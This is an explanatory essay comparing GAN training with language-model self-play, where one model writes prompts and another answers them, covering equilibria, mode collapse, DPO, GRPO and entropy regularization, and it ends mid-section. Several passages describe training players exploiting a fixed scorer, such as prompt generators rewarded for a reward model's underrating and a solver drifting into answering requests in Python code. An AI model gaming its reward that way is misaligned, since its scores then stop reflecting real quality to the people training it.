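# What GAN training teaches about language models that write challenges for each other

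## The two training games and how their roles compare

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The GAN generator turns random noise into samples such as images. The discriminator receives a mix of real and generated samples and estimates how likely each is to be real. The GAN generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator mistakes for real ones, while the discriminator learns to make fewer mistakes. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Sharma, 2023) describes GANs as the mainstay of deep generative modelling for almost a decade, but notoriously hard to train.

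Some language models now train in a similar arrangement. One model, the prompt generator, writes questions or instructions, and another, the solver, answers them. Papers also call the prompt generator by names such as creator, proposer and challenger. A scorer turns each answer into a number, and both models train on that number. The scorer may be a program that checks the answer, a vote among the solver's own attempts, or a reward model, a network trained on human or AI preferences to rate responses. This arrangement is attractive because a model can keep training after human-written tasks run out.

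These loops have failed in ways that GAN researchers would recognize. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of prompt generators that drifted towards trivial tasks, such as programs that return their input unchanged, and of solvers whose performance peaked early and then fell. Whether the GAN literature can explain or fix such failures depends on how similar the two games are.

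### The GAN and its ideal equilibrium

Let $p_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution of real samples and $p_g$ the distribution of the samples that the GAN generator $G$ makes from noise $z$. The discriminator $D$ gives each sample $x$ a number $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. Both networks act on a single quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

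The first term is large when the discriminator gives real samples a high probability, and the second is large when it gives generated samples a low probability. The discriminator's updates raise the sum. The GAN generator affects only the second term, and its updates lower that term. The game is zero-sum because one network gains exactly what the other loses.

Suppose the GAN generator stays fixed for a moment. At any point $x$ the discriminator has to choose a value $D(x)$ that makes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$ as large as possible. An expression of the form $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ peaks at $y = a/(a+b)$, so the optimal discriminator is

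$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

An optimal discriminator outputs 0.75 where real samples are three times as common as generated ones, and 0 where only generated samples occur. A well-trained discriminator therefore estimates the ratio between the two distributions at every point, which shows where generated samples are too frequent and where they are too rare.

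Goodfellow and colleagues then substitute $D^*$ into the objective, which leaves the GAN generator to minimize $-\log 4 + 2\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \| p_g)$. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and equals zero only when they are identical. The GAN generator therefore reaches the minimum, $-\log 4$, only when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$. The discriminator then outputs one half everywhere because it cannot tell real samples from generated ones. At this ideal equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, and the generated samples reproduce the full real distribution.

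The accompanying convergence proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every step and that training adjusts the distribution $p_g$ directly, which makes the problem convex. Real training adjusts the weights of a network, and Goodfellow and colleagues concede that no guarantee covers that case. In practice they alternated $k$ discriminator updates with one update of the GAN generator, and set $k=1$ because it required the least computation. They also trained the GAN generator to maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimizing $\log(1-D(G(z)))$, which provides almost no gradient early in training, when the discriminator rejects generated samples with near certainty. The new objective has the same fixed point and a much stronger gradient. With this substitution the two losses no longer add up to zero, so even the ordinary GAN is not strictly the zero-sum game described in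 the theory.

### How preference optimization works

A language model writes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), each drawn at random from a distribution that the model computes. Preference optimization shifts those distributions to make preferred responses more likely.

Reward modelling usually starts with a collection of comparisons, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each response has a hidden score $r$, and the first of two responses beats the second with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A response that scores two points higher therefore wins about 88 per cent of the time. A reward model learns these scores by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the comparisons. The relativistic GAN, a later GAN variant, compares real and generated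 samples with a loss of the same form.

Reinforcement learning can then train the language model to get higher scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving away from where it started. The standard objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model in training and a reference copy of it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps responses in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since the model might otherwise collapse onto single high-scoring answers.

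Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that paper introduced, does not need a separate reward model. For any reward $r$, the best policy under the KL penalty gives each response the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in reward between responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The result is a loss on response pairs, $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\big)$, which ordinary gradient descent can minimize.

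Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is the reinforcement learning method in most of the loops below. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response receives an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. GRPO estimates the expected reward from the group's answers, whereas older methods train a second network to predict it. GRPO therefore needs many answers per prompt, a drawback that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*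 (2025) also points out. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question.

### One round between a prompt generator and a solver

*CompassPlay* (2026) defines the common core for coding and theorem-proving tasks. The prompt generator receives some context, such as earlier tasks or a seed theorem, and writes a new task. The solver makes $k$ attempts at the task. A verifier, either a Python interpreter or the proof checker Lean, marks each attempt 1 or 0, and this mark is the solver's reward for that attempt. The average of the marks is the pass rate $s$. The prompt generator's reward depends on $s$, and a common choice is $1-s$ for tasks that the solver gets right sometimes but not always. With this choice, the prompt generator receives a reward of 0.75 for a task solved in two out of eight attempts, and 0.25 for one solved in six out of eight.

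A filter often screens newly written tasks before they are used in training. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), every task is a program with an input. The computer first runs the program to obtain the true output, and a data gate then either admits the task to the solver's training pool or rejects it.

The two players receive unequal information. The solver receives the text of the prompt. In the plain form of the loop, the prompt generator doesn't receive the solver's answers, only one number per prompt based on them. The scorer receives both the prompt and the answer.

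*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a full training round for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer, using a learned judge (another name for a reward model). The round has three phases, and only one model changes in each.

1. The prompt generator trains for 5 steps. It writes a batch of tasks, the fixed solver answers each of them several times, and the fixed judge scores the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. A task earns 1 minus its average score, less a penalty if it resembles others in the batch. Malformed tasks earn −1 or less. The whole batch of tasks serves as one GRPO group.
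2. The solver trains for 15 steps. The prompt generator, now fixed, writes a larger pool of tasks, and the procedure keeps those on which the solver's scores vary most. The solver's reward is simply the judge's score.
3. The judge trains for 8 steps with the Bradley–Terry loss, on pairs of answers from the latest models.

Most loops stop after the second phase. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) alternates between two models in the same way but has no judge. The prompt generator writes a question and a hint, and is rewarded according to how much the hint lowers the probability that the answering model gives to its own unaided answer. GRPO trains the prompt generator, and DPO then trains the answering model to prefer the answers it gave with the hint to those it gave without it.

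Some methods also train both roles together instead of alternating between them. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model fills both roles. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also uses one model. A special instruction switches it into the role of prompt generator, and training adds the two losses and takes a single gradient step on the sum. A GAN has no counterpart to this because its two networks share no weights. In a shared model, an update that improves the answers also changes the prompts in the next round.

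### Two ways to match the roles

The loop has three parts and a GAN has only two, so their roles can be matched in two ways. The prompt generator can correspond to the GAN generator and the solver to the discriminator. Alternatively, the solver can correspond to the GAN generator and the reward model to the discriminator.

| | GAN | Prompt generator against solver | Solver against reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
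| Who produces samples | GAN generator, from noise | Prompt generator, from an instruction and sometimes examples | Solver, from a prompt |
| Who responds to them | Discriminator, with a probability | Solver, with an answer that a third party scores | Reward model, with a score |
| What rewards the producer | A high probability of "real" | A low pass rate above zero, or a low score | A high score |
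| What rewards the responder | Telling real from generated | Correct or high-scoring answers | Nothing while it stays fixed |
| Real data | A sample of it at every discriminator update | Often none | Preference pairs collected beforehand |
| Does the responder keep learning? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Ideal end point | Generated distribution equals the real one | No agreed one | Reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$ |

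The prompt generator resembles a GAN generator in that it and its opponent both keep learning from each other's current behaviour. But unlike a GAN's discriminator, the solver answers prompts and does not judge whether they are genuine. The prompt generator succeeds when those answers are poor, whatever the prompt looks like.

The solver is like a GAN generator in that it produces samples and another network scores them. But if the reward model never changes, there is no second player, and the solver faces an ordinary optimization problem whose solution for each prompt is given by the formula behind DPO. Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training a GAN generator for long without updating the discriminator, because the generator then maps many noise inputs to the same output. Solvers routinely train for long against a fixed reward model, and the KL penalty supplies part of the restraint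 that a learning discriminator would otherwise provide.

Because the solver takes part in both pairings, a prompt generator rewarded for low scores is rewarded just as much when the reward model underrates a good answer as when the solver answers badly. The Bradley–Terry loss makes underrating easier to reach. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions imply the same preferences whenever they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. This is harmless to the solver, because its training compares answers to the same prompt. But the prompt generators of Chu and colleagues and of Kuba and colleagues are rewarded by comparing average scores across different prompts, and the Bradley–Terry loss does not fix how the scale for one prompt relates to the scale for another. A low average may mean that the prompt is hard, or only that the reward model scores all answers to that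 prompt low. Pass rates from a program do not have this defect, and neither do rewards that use the gap in score between two answers to the same prompt.

### Where the likeness to a GAN breaks down

In a GAN, every update of the discriminator uses real samples. These samples define the target distribution, which in theory the generator matches at the ideal equilibrium. A loop that starts from no data has no such distribution for its prompts to match. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, note that a prompt generator could train to match the true distribution of user prompts, much as a GAN does, if that distribution were known. They treat it as unknown and use a worst-case rule instead. Some systems use a little real data. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, show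 their prompt generator up to five human-written examples at a time, drawn from 1 to 5 per cent of a set of 232,000. The examples steer the prompts, but no discriminator penalizes departures from them.

The scorer also differs from a discriminator because it usually stays fixed. A discriminator keeps learning from the GAN generator's latest samples, so a trick that fools it now becomes less effective later. A Python interpreter does not change, nor does the reward model in Language Self-Play. The interpreter is the safer of the two because it applies one correct rule everywhere, whereas a reward model keeps repeating the same mistakes. When checking a solution is about as hard as finding it, *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) instead treats the majority answer among the solver's attempts as correct, on the grounds that the prompt generator's own solution deserves no more trust than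 the solver's. This scorer changes with the solver, so if the solver becomes consistently wrong, the majority answer will be wrong too.

A scorer that keeps learning can improve the results. Chu and colleagues compared their full system with a version whose judge stayed fixed. The two performed similarly for three iterations, but then the fixed-judge version levelled off and ended 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. Unlike a discriminator, their judge has no real samples to learn from. Instead, the procedure labels one answer as better based on how it was produced. It ranks the solver's answer above the prompt generator's attempt at the same task, and an answer assembled from solved subtasks above one written in a single go. An outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the first kind of label 88 per cent of the time at the start and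 about 66 per cent later. It agreed with the second kind only 21 per cent of the time in the first iteration, and did not agree more than half the time until the fourth. So for a while most labels of the second kind taught the judge wrong preferences, but the system still improved. These results come from models of at most 8 billion parameters.

The training signal also reaches the two generators differently. A GAN generator outputs numbers, such as the brightness of pixels, that can change by tiny amounts. Backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the loss, can therefore run from the discriminator's output back through the image and into the GAN generator, giving each pixel a direction in which to change. It can't run through text this way because there is nothing halfway between two words. Sharma's survey lists discrete output among the things a GAN generator cannot learn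 to produce, and Rafailov and colleagues give the same reason for using reinforcement learning on language models. The prompt generator writes a whole prompt, the solver writes several whole answers, and the prompt generator receives one number for the prompt.

The prompt generator therefore gets a much poorer signal than a GAN generator does, and the game is probably slower. If a batch has 100 prompts with 8 answers each, the prompt generator learns from 100 noisy numbers, each an average over 8 answers. It can reinforce only prompts that it already sometimes produces, so it has to find a weakness in the solver or the reward model by chance before training can exploit it. A GAN generator can follow the gradient towards a discriminator's weakness without first producing a sample that exposes it. GAN techniques that work by smoothing the discriminator's gradient with respect to the sample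 also can't carry over, because no gradient passes through the sample when the challenge is a written prompt.

The last difference is in the payoffs. Kuba and colleagues built a zero-sum loop called LSP-Zero, in which the solver maximizes a reward and the prompt generator minimizes it. A KL penalty applies to both roles, and it also discourages the prompt generator from writing prompts that are hard to answer only because they are meaningless. In some runs, the play still degenerated into what the paper calls adversarial nonsense. With one reward model, for instance, the solver began answering most requests in Python code. To fix this, Kuba and colleagues added a score for the overall quality of the exchange to both roles' rewards, so the game was no longer zero-sum. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. The quality score made training more stable but barely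 changed the final results. Against the untrained model, on a benchmark where an even match means winning a third of the time, the zero-sum version won 40.1 per cent of comparisons and the version with the quality score won 40.6 per cent.

Other training loops mix cooperation and competition from the outset. Chu and colleagues call theirs adversarial but not strictly zero-sum, because it penalises repetition and bad format. In *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains models to find information with a search engine, a question counts as valid only if the solver can answer it when given the retrieved documents. The two roles cooperate on that test and otherwise compete. R-Zero, as Yu and colleagues describe it, rewards the prompt generator most when the solver's pass rate is 50 per cent. Both players therefore gain if the solver improves on a prompt from 20 to 50 per cent, and their interests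 conflict only above 50 per cent.

Liu and colleagues applied the Absolute Zero method to a model with 3 billion parameters, and their nine-iteration run shows both patterns. On tasks that ask for a program's input given its output, the two roles competed. The solver's average reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94 while the prompt generator's fell from −0.15 to −0.46. On tasks that ask for the program itself, both averages rose, from −0.30 to −0.15 for the solver and from −0.78 to −0.33 for the prompt generator. Part of this joint rise may come from a drop in malformed output. The rewards for difficulty and correctness cannot fall below zero, so the negative averages suggest that both roles were penalized for such errors.

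### The curriculum objection

One could conclude from this that the comparison with GANs is mistaken from the start. In *Position*, the slides for the conference talk on their paper, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) say that these loops are not real self-play, since they are not zero-sum and have no Nash equilibrium, and that they resemble "autonomous Curriculum Learning". In machine learning, a curriculum is a schedule that matches the difficulty of the training tasks to the learner's current ability. On this view, the prompt generator selects practice material, and calling it an adversary leads people to ask the wrong questions.

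Liu and colleagues do not accept the curriculum as a full account either. They argue that difficulty combines several things, such as the length of the search and the work needed to check an answer. A curriculum can become nominally harder while repeating tasks with the same structure. They would rather treat the loop as a way to produce training data, and judge it by how much learnable information the data contains, meaning structure, as opposed to noise, that a model of limited size and computing budget can absorb and reuse. They estimate this by training a model on the data and adding up how much its prediction errors shrink. In the nine-iteration run, rewards mostly rose, while this measure fluctuated with no upward trend.

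Those jumps are weaker evidence about the data than they look. For tasks that ask for the program, the estimates are about 76,000 bits in five of the nine iterations and about 460,000 to 474,000 in the other four. Estimates for the other two kinds of task also form two separate clusters. The method takes its estimate from the point in training that gives the shortest overall description of the data, so a small shift in that point could change the estimate greatly. Liu and colleagues call the experiments diagnostic and note that the measure is recent and not yet widely validated. A firmer conclusion is that rising rewards do not establish that the tasks are getting more useful.

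The claim that no equilibrium exists is too strong as a general statement. LSP-Zero is a minimax game in the same sense as a GAN. Ye and colleagues define their loop as a game over regret, the gap between the best possible reward on a prompt and the solver's own. They state that under mild assumptions a local Nash equilibrium gives the solver a locally optimal worst-case guarantee, though their working algorithm only approximates that game. A game also doesn't need opposed payoffs to have an equilibrium. Suppose that, under R-Zero's reward, the solver answers every prompt correctly. The prompt generator then earns nothing for difficulty whatever it writes, the solver cannot improve, and neither gains by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But it barely constrains which prompts the loop will produce, whereas the equilibrium of a GAN completely determines the generated distribution.

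With a fixed scorer, the choice of prompts can't change the best policy for a solver of unlimited capacity, which is to give the highest-scoring answer to every prompt. In a GAN, each network's best response depends on what the other is doing. The choice of prompts in the loop affects the solver only because it has finite capacity and training time, and practice on some prompts changes its answers to others. A curriculum is useful for such a solver, which is a deeper reason to take the curriculum view seriously. The argument weakens when the scorer also changes, as it does with majority votes and with the judge of Chu and colleagues, because the best answer can then change from round to round.

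The number one half appears in both games by coincidence. In a GAN, it results from training, when the discriminator can no longer tell real data from generated data. R-Zero sets a pass rate of one half as the target in its reward, because right and wrong answers are then most evenly mixed and GRPO has the most to compare. Reaching that rate does not show whether training is finished.

The parts of GAN theory that rest on the ideal equilibrium do not apply here, because the distribution of real requests never enters the loop. Nobody can expect the prompts to converge to that distribution, or use the distance to it to measure progress. But GANs usually failed before reaching equilibrium, in networks that the convergence proof did not cover, and several of the causes require neither real data nor opposed payoffs. Those causes can also affect a curriculum written by a model that is itself in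 training. A player that maximizes a score against a fixed opponent gains nothing by spreading its output over many equally good options. A player that learns much faster than its opponent can leave it without a usable signal, as happens when the discriminator rejects everything, or when a solver passes or fails every prompt and all GRPO advantages are zero. And when both players react to each other, one may improve against behaviour that the other soon abandons.

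## Why a generator collapses onto a few outputs

Mode collapse occurs when a generator produces only a few kinds of output although many would be valid. A mode is a region where real samples cluster, such as each of the ten digits in a set of handwritten digits. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, complete collapse onto a single output is rare but partial collapse is common. A partly collapsed generator may make many images with the same colours or textures, or many views of the same dog.

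### Telling mode collapse from other faults

Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for two different faults. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model trained on animal pictures that include lizards. The model may never draw a lizard, although its other animals remain varied, a fault also called mode dropping. Or it may turn very different noise inputs into the same picture of a lizard. Either fault can occur without the other, but most papers do not separate them.

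Lin and colleagues formally define the first fault. A real distribution $P$ and a generated distribution $Q$ show $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-mode collapse, with $\varepsilon < \delta$, if some set of samples has probability at least $\delta$ under $P$ and at most $\varepsilon$ under $Q$. Suppose real samples are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. One GAN generator covers only the part from 0.2 to 1. Another covers the whole interval, but produces 30 per cent of its samples in the left half and 70 per cent in the right half. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the real distribution, meaning that no set of samples differs in probability from the real distribution by more than 0.2. But the first generator misses a fifth of the data entirely ($\varepsilon = 0$, $\delta = 0.2$), while the second still gives its worst-covered fifth a probability of 0.12.

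Memorization, the copying of training samples, is a separate problem from collapse. A GAN generator that copied every training image equally often would cover every mode and create nothing new. Researchers usually test for memorization by looking for a generated image's nearest neighbour in the training set. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) reversed this search to detect dropped modes. They looked for the noise input whose output came closest to a given training image, because an image from a dropped mode has no close match among the generator's outputs.

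Collapse is also different from poor sample quality, and it can even improve sample quality. Metz and colleagues point out that a network that covers fewer modes has more capacity for each, and that the common modes look more typical anyway. Someone who inspects only a few samples may therefore prefer the collapsed model.

### A linear payoff gives no reward for variety

A fixed discriminator amounts to a table of scores, with one score $s(x)$ for every possible sample $x$. The GAN generator's payoff is the average score of its samples:

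$$\sum_x p_g(x)\,s(x)$$

This expression is linear in the probabilities $p_g(x)$. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so putting all the probability on the highest-scoring sample is a best response. If several samples tie for the highest score, any mixture of them does equally well. Metz and colleagues conclude that each ordinary update of the GAN generator is a partial collapse towards a single point.

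*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans et al., 2016) describes the same problem in terms of gradients. The discriminator scores each sample separately, so its gradients don't push samples apart. Near collapse, the gradients for similar samples point in similar directions, and all the outputs move towards the point that currently looks most realistic to the discriminator. The discriminator then learns to reject that point, but identical outputs receive identical gradients, so they move away together and never separate.

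Whether a generator benefits from collapse depends on whether it or the discriminator responds last. Suppose the real data is half cats and half dogs, and a fixed discriminator $D$ gives cats a 0.6 probability of being real and dogs 0.5. The GAN generator minimizes the average of $\log(1-D(x))$ over its outputs. This value is −0.92 for a cat and −0.69 for a dog, so the generator does better by producing only cats (an average of −0.92) than by producing an even mixture (−0.80).

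If the discriminator can respond fully to whatever the GAN generator does, an even mixture of cats and dogs becomes better for the generator than cats alone. The generator is trained to minimize the value of the game. When it produces only cats, the optimal discriminator outputs 1/3 for cats and 1 for dogs, and the value is −0.95. When it produces the even mixture, the optimal discriminator outputs 1/2 for both, and the value falls to −1.39.

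The first calculation resembles $\max_D \min_G$, where the GAN generator optimizes last and can put everything on one sample. The second follows $\min_G \max_D$, the order GAN theory assumes, where the discriminator optimizes against each candidate GAN generator. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, simultaneous gradient descent does not clearly favour either order, and it often behaves like $\max_D \min_G$. The tutorial also rejects the common explanation that the Jensen–Shannon divergence causes collapse. GANs that minimize a different divergence also collapse, often onto fewer modes than the Jensen–Shannon divergence would favour.

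### Unrolling, minibatch discrimination and packing

Metz and colleagues tried to restore the correct order. Before each update of the GAN generator, their method simulates $K$ gradient steps of the discriminator, which take its weights from $\theta_D$ to $\theta_D^K$. The GAN generator then minimizes its loss against the simulated discriminator, and backpropagation runs through all $K$ steps:

$$\frac{d f_K}{d\theta_G} = \frac{\partial f(\theta_G,\theta_D^K)}{\partial\theta_G} + \frac{\partial f(\theta_G,\theta_D^K)}{\partial\theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}$$

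Ordinary training uses only the first term. The second term measures how the discriminator's learning would change if the GAN generator changed. If the outputs start to gather at one point, the simulated discriminator lowers its score there, and the second term adds the effect of this future loss to the gradient. Giving the real discriminator $K$ extra updates does not have the same effect, because the GAN generator's gradient is still computed with the updated discriminator held fixed.

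Salimans and colleagues instead let the discriminator compare each sample with the rest of its batch. Their method, minibatch discrimination, computes a set of features for each sample and measures how close they are to those of every other sample. It adds up these similarities and passes the totals to the discriminator's next layer. The discriminator still labels one sample at a time, but it can recognize a generated sample by its unusual similarity to the others.

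Lin and colleagues' PacGAN is simpler. The discriminator receives $m$ samples joined into one input, either all real or all generated, and gives the pack a single label. For packs of two, the GAN generator's payoff becomes $\sum_{x,x'} p_g(x)\,p_g(x')\,s(x,x')$. This payoff is quadratic in $p_g$, so the argument for a single best sample no longer applies. In the interval example, both GAN generators are at a distance of 0.2 from the real distribution when samples are judged singly. With packs of two, the distance rises to 0.36 for the generator that lost a fifth of the data and 0.24 for the other. With packs of four, the distances are 0.59 and 0.34, so packing penalizes the generator that lost data more heavily.

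All three methods have results on two standard tests. In the first, a GAN must reproduce eight small clusters of points arranged in a ring. The second, stacked MNIST, uses images with one handwritten digit in each of the red, green and blue channels, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. A separate classifier identifies the digits in each generated image, and researchers count the combinations that occur. The table gives averages, and its last two columns are for discriminators a quarter and half the size of the GAN generator.

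| Method | Ring (of 8) | Stacked MNIST, quarter size (of 1,000) | Stacked MNIST, half size (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN, run by Metz and colleagues | One at a time | 30.6 | 628.0 |
| Unrolled GAN, 10 steps | All 8, judged from plots | 327.2 | 817.4 |
| Plain GAN, run by Lin and colleagues | 6.3 | 78.5 | 487.7 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 4.3 | 264.1 | 837.1 |
| PacGAN, packs of 2 | 7.9 | 484.5 | 840.7 |
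| PacGAN, packs of 4 | 7.8 | 667.4 | 820.2 |

On the ring, the plain GAN of Metz and colleagues moved from cluster to cluster without spreading out, while the unrolled version soon covered the whole ring. Their reversed search gave a similar result on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Of the four settings compared, ten unrolling steps gave the closest match for 61 per cent of the training images, and zero steps did for less than 1 per cent. Samples from all four looked about equally good.

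Packing has the best results in the table, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Lin and colleagues copied the unrolled results from the earlier paper, and their own plain GAN performed differently from that paper's. Minibatch discrimination also depended heavily on the set-up. It did well on stacked MNIST in the table but found only 24.5 combinations with another architecture. With that architecture, a plain GAN found 78.9 and PacGAN found all 1,000 in every trial. Salimans and colleagues had judged minibatch discrimination mainly by how its images looked, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* warned users to copy the published code exactly.

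Metz and colleagues also found that networks of a reasonable size covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling, so they had to shrink the networks to see unrolling have an effect. A strong enough discriminator can therefore overcome the tendency to collapse.

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) attributes collapse to the discriminator's loss. An ordinary discriminator only has to separate real samples from generated ones. If a single boundary does this, the generator can push all its samples just across it at one place. The paper's relativistic loss scores each generated sample against a real one, which keeps a boundary near every real sample. With the same stabilizing penalties, a GAN with this loss covered all 1,000 digit combinations in stacked MNIST, against 693 for the classic loss. But against a fixed discriminator, the generator's objective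 is still an average over its samples, so producing a single point remains a best response. The improvement must therefore come from how the discriminator changes during training.

### The same argument for prompts

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, proposed Game-theoretical Preference Optimization (GPO), in which the prompt generator $\mu$ and the solver $\pi$ are separate language models, and a reward model gives the response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the score $r(x,y)$. Their game is

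$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] - R_{\text{div}}(x)\Big]$$

The diversity reward $R_{\text{div}}(x)$ is higher for prompts that differ from earlier ones. The prompt generator therefore gains from low-scoring responses and from novelty.

Let $V(x)$ be the solver's average reward on prompt $x$. Without the diversity reward, the prompt generator minimizes $\sum_x \mu(x)V(x)$, which is linear in its probabilities $\mu(x)$, like the GAN generator's payoff. Zheng and colleagues state that without an entropy term, the prompt generator converges to the single prompt with the lowest expected reward.

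Changing which player moves first does not prevent the prompt generator from collapsing. In a GAN, collapse no longer benefits the generator once the discriminator has fully responded, because the optimal discriminator's score for a sample depends on how often that sample occurs. But a solver of unlimited capacity can choose the best answer to each prompt separately, however common the prompt is. After the solver has fully responded, the prompt generator minimizes $\sum_x \mu(x)\max_y r(x,y)$, which is still linear in $\mu$, so its best choice is the one prompt whose best possible answer scores lowest. That score is low either because nobody could answer the prompt well or because the reward model underrates every answer to it. Zheng and colleagues prove that the game has the same value in both orders.

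So a collapsed GAN has failed to reach its equilibrium, whereas a prompt generator that keeps writing the same prompt may already be at equilibrium. Unrolling the solver's updates would not remove that equilibrium, because it only restores the order of optimization, which makes no difference here. Methods that compare samples with each other, such as GPO's diversity reward, are more promising because they change the payoff. A packed discriminator learns from real data how varied its packs should be, but GPO has no such reference, so someone has to set the weight of its diversity reward by hand.

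Real solvers have limited capacity, which weakens the argument somewhat. A solver that practises mostly on one prompt will improve on that prompt first, and another prompt may then become the hardest. This creates an incentive for the prompt generator to switch to that one, though not necessarily to produce a wider variety.

### What an entropy term does

In a simplified version of the game, Zheng and colleagues replace the diversity reward with entropy, $H(\mu) = -\sum_x \mu(x)\log\mu(x)$, which is zero for a single prompt and largest when all prompts are equally likely. The prompt generator minimizes $\sum_x \mu(x)V(x) - \gamma H(\mu)$, and its best response is

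$$\mu(x) \propto \exp\big(-V(x)/\gamma\big)$$

If the solver's mean rewards on three prompts are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, a generator trained without an entropy term puts all its probability on the first prompt. With an entropy weight of $\gamma = 0.1$, the probabilities are about 94, 5 and 2 per cent, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ they are about 50, 27 and 22 per cent. The extra variety makes the prompts easier on average, raising the solver's mean reward from 0.20 without entropy to 0.22 at $\gamma = 0.1$ and 0.37 at $\gamma = 0.5$.

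The formula printed for this version has the wrong sign. Zheng and colleagues set the diversity reward to $\gamma\log\mu_{t-1}(x)$, where $\mu_{t-1}$ is the prompt generator from the previous round. This reward is higher for prompts that were already common, so each round would exaggerate the existing imbalance. The entropy objective requires $-\gamma\log\mu_{t-1}(x)$. With that sign and small enough steps, repeated updates against a fixed solver settle at the shares above. The prompt generator's update also subtracts its KL penalty from a quantity that it minimizes, which would reward large changes instead of limiting them. Both errors look like slips of notation, since the surrounding text describes the intended effects correctly. The experiments use a different diversity reward, which has the right sign.

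Even with the correct sign, GPO's KL penalty cannot replace the entropy term. It penalizes the prompt generator for moving away from its version in the previous round, which slows collapse but doesn't stop it. Against a fixed solver, each round multiplies a prompt's probability by $\exp(-V(x)/\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If $\eta = 1$ and the three prompts start with equal probability, their probabilities are 50, 27 and 22 per cent after two rounds and 94, 5 and 2 per cent after ten. With further rounds, the first prompt's probability approaches 100 per cent.

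With a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, the generator stops concentrating on a few outputs at some point. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty leaves every output with a probability above zero if the reference model does, and concludes that the generator cannot collapse. This is true only in a narrow sense, because a distribution of 94, 5 and 2 per cent also meets the condition. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as only opposing the pressure from the reward and needing careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that outcomes occur in proportion to their rewards. If each prompt in the example earned 1 minus the solver's mean reward, the shares would be 47, 29 and 24 per cent.

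The exponential formula also assumes that the model can represent any distribution, but a real network may not be able to represent the varied optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in that case, training with a small penalty favours whichever reachable model has the highest share of valid outputs, even if that model has collapsed.

Entropy has another weakness when the outputs are text, because it counts every wording as a separate prompt. Suppose the hardest of the three prompts has 100 paraphrases with the same reward. At $\gamma = 0.5$, these paraphrases together take 99 per cent of the probability. Entropy is then high, but nearly all the generated prompts mean the same thing. GPO's practical diversity reward partly avoids this problem. Half of it penalizes word sequences shared with earlier prompts, and the other half penalizes similarity of meaning,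 measured by comparing sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning).

### GPO's convergence theorem

The theorem measures how far two strategies are from equilibrium by the Nash gap:

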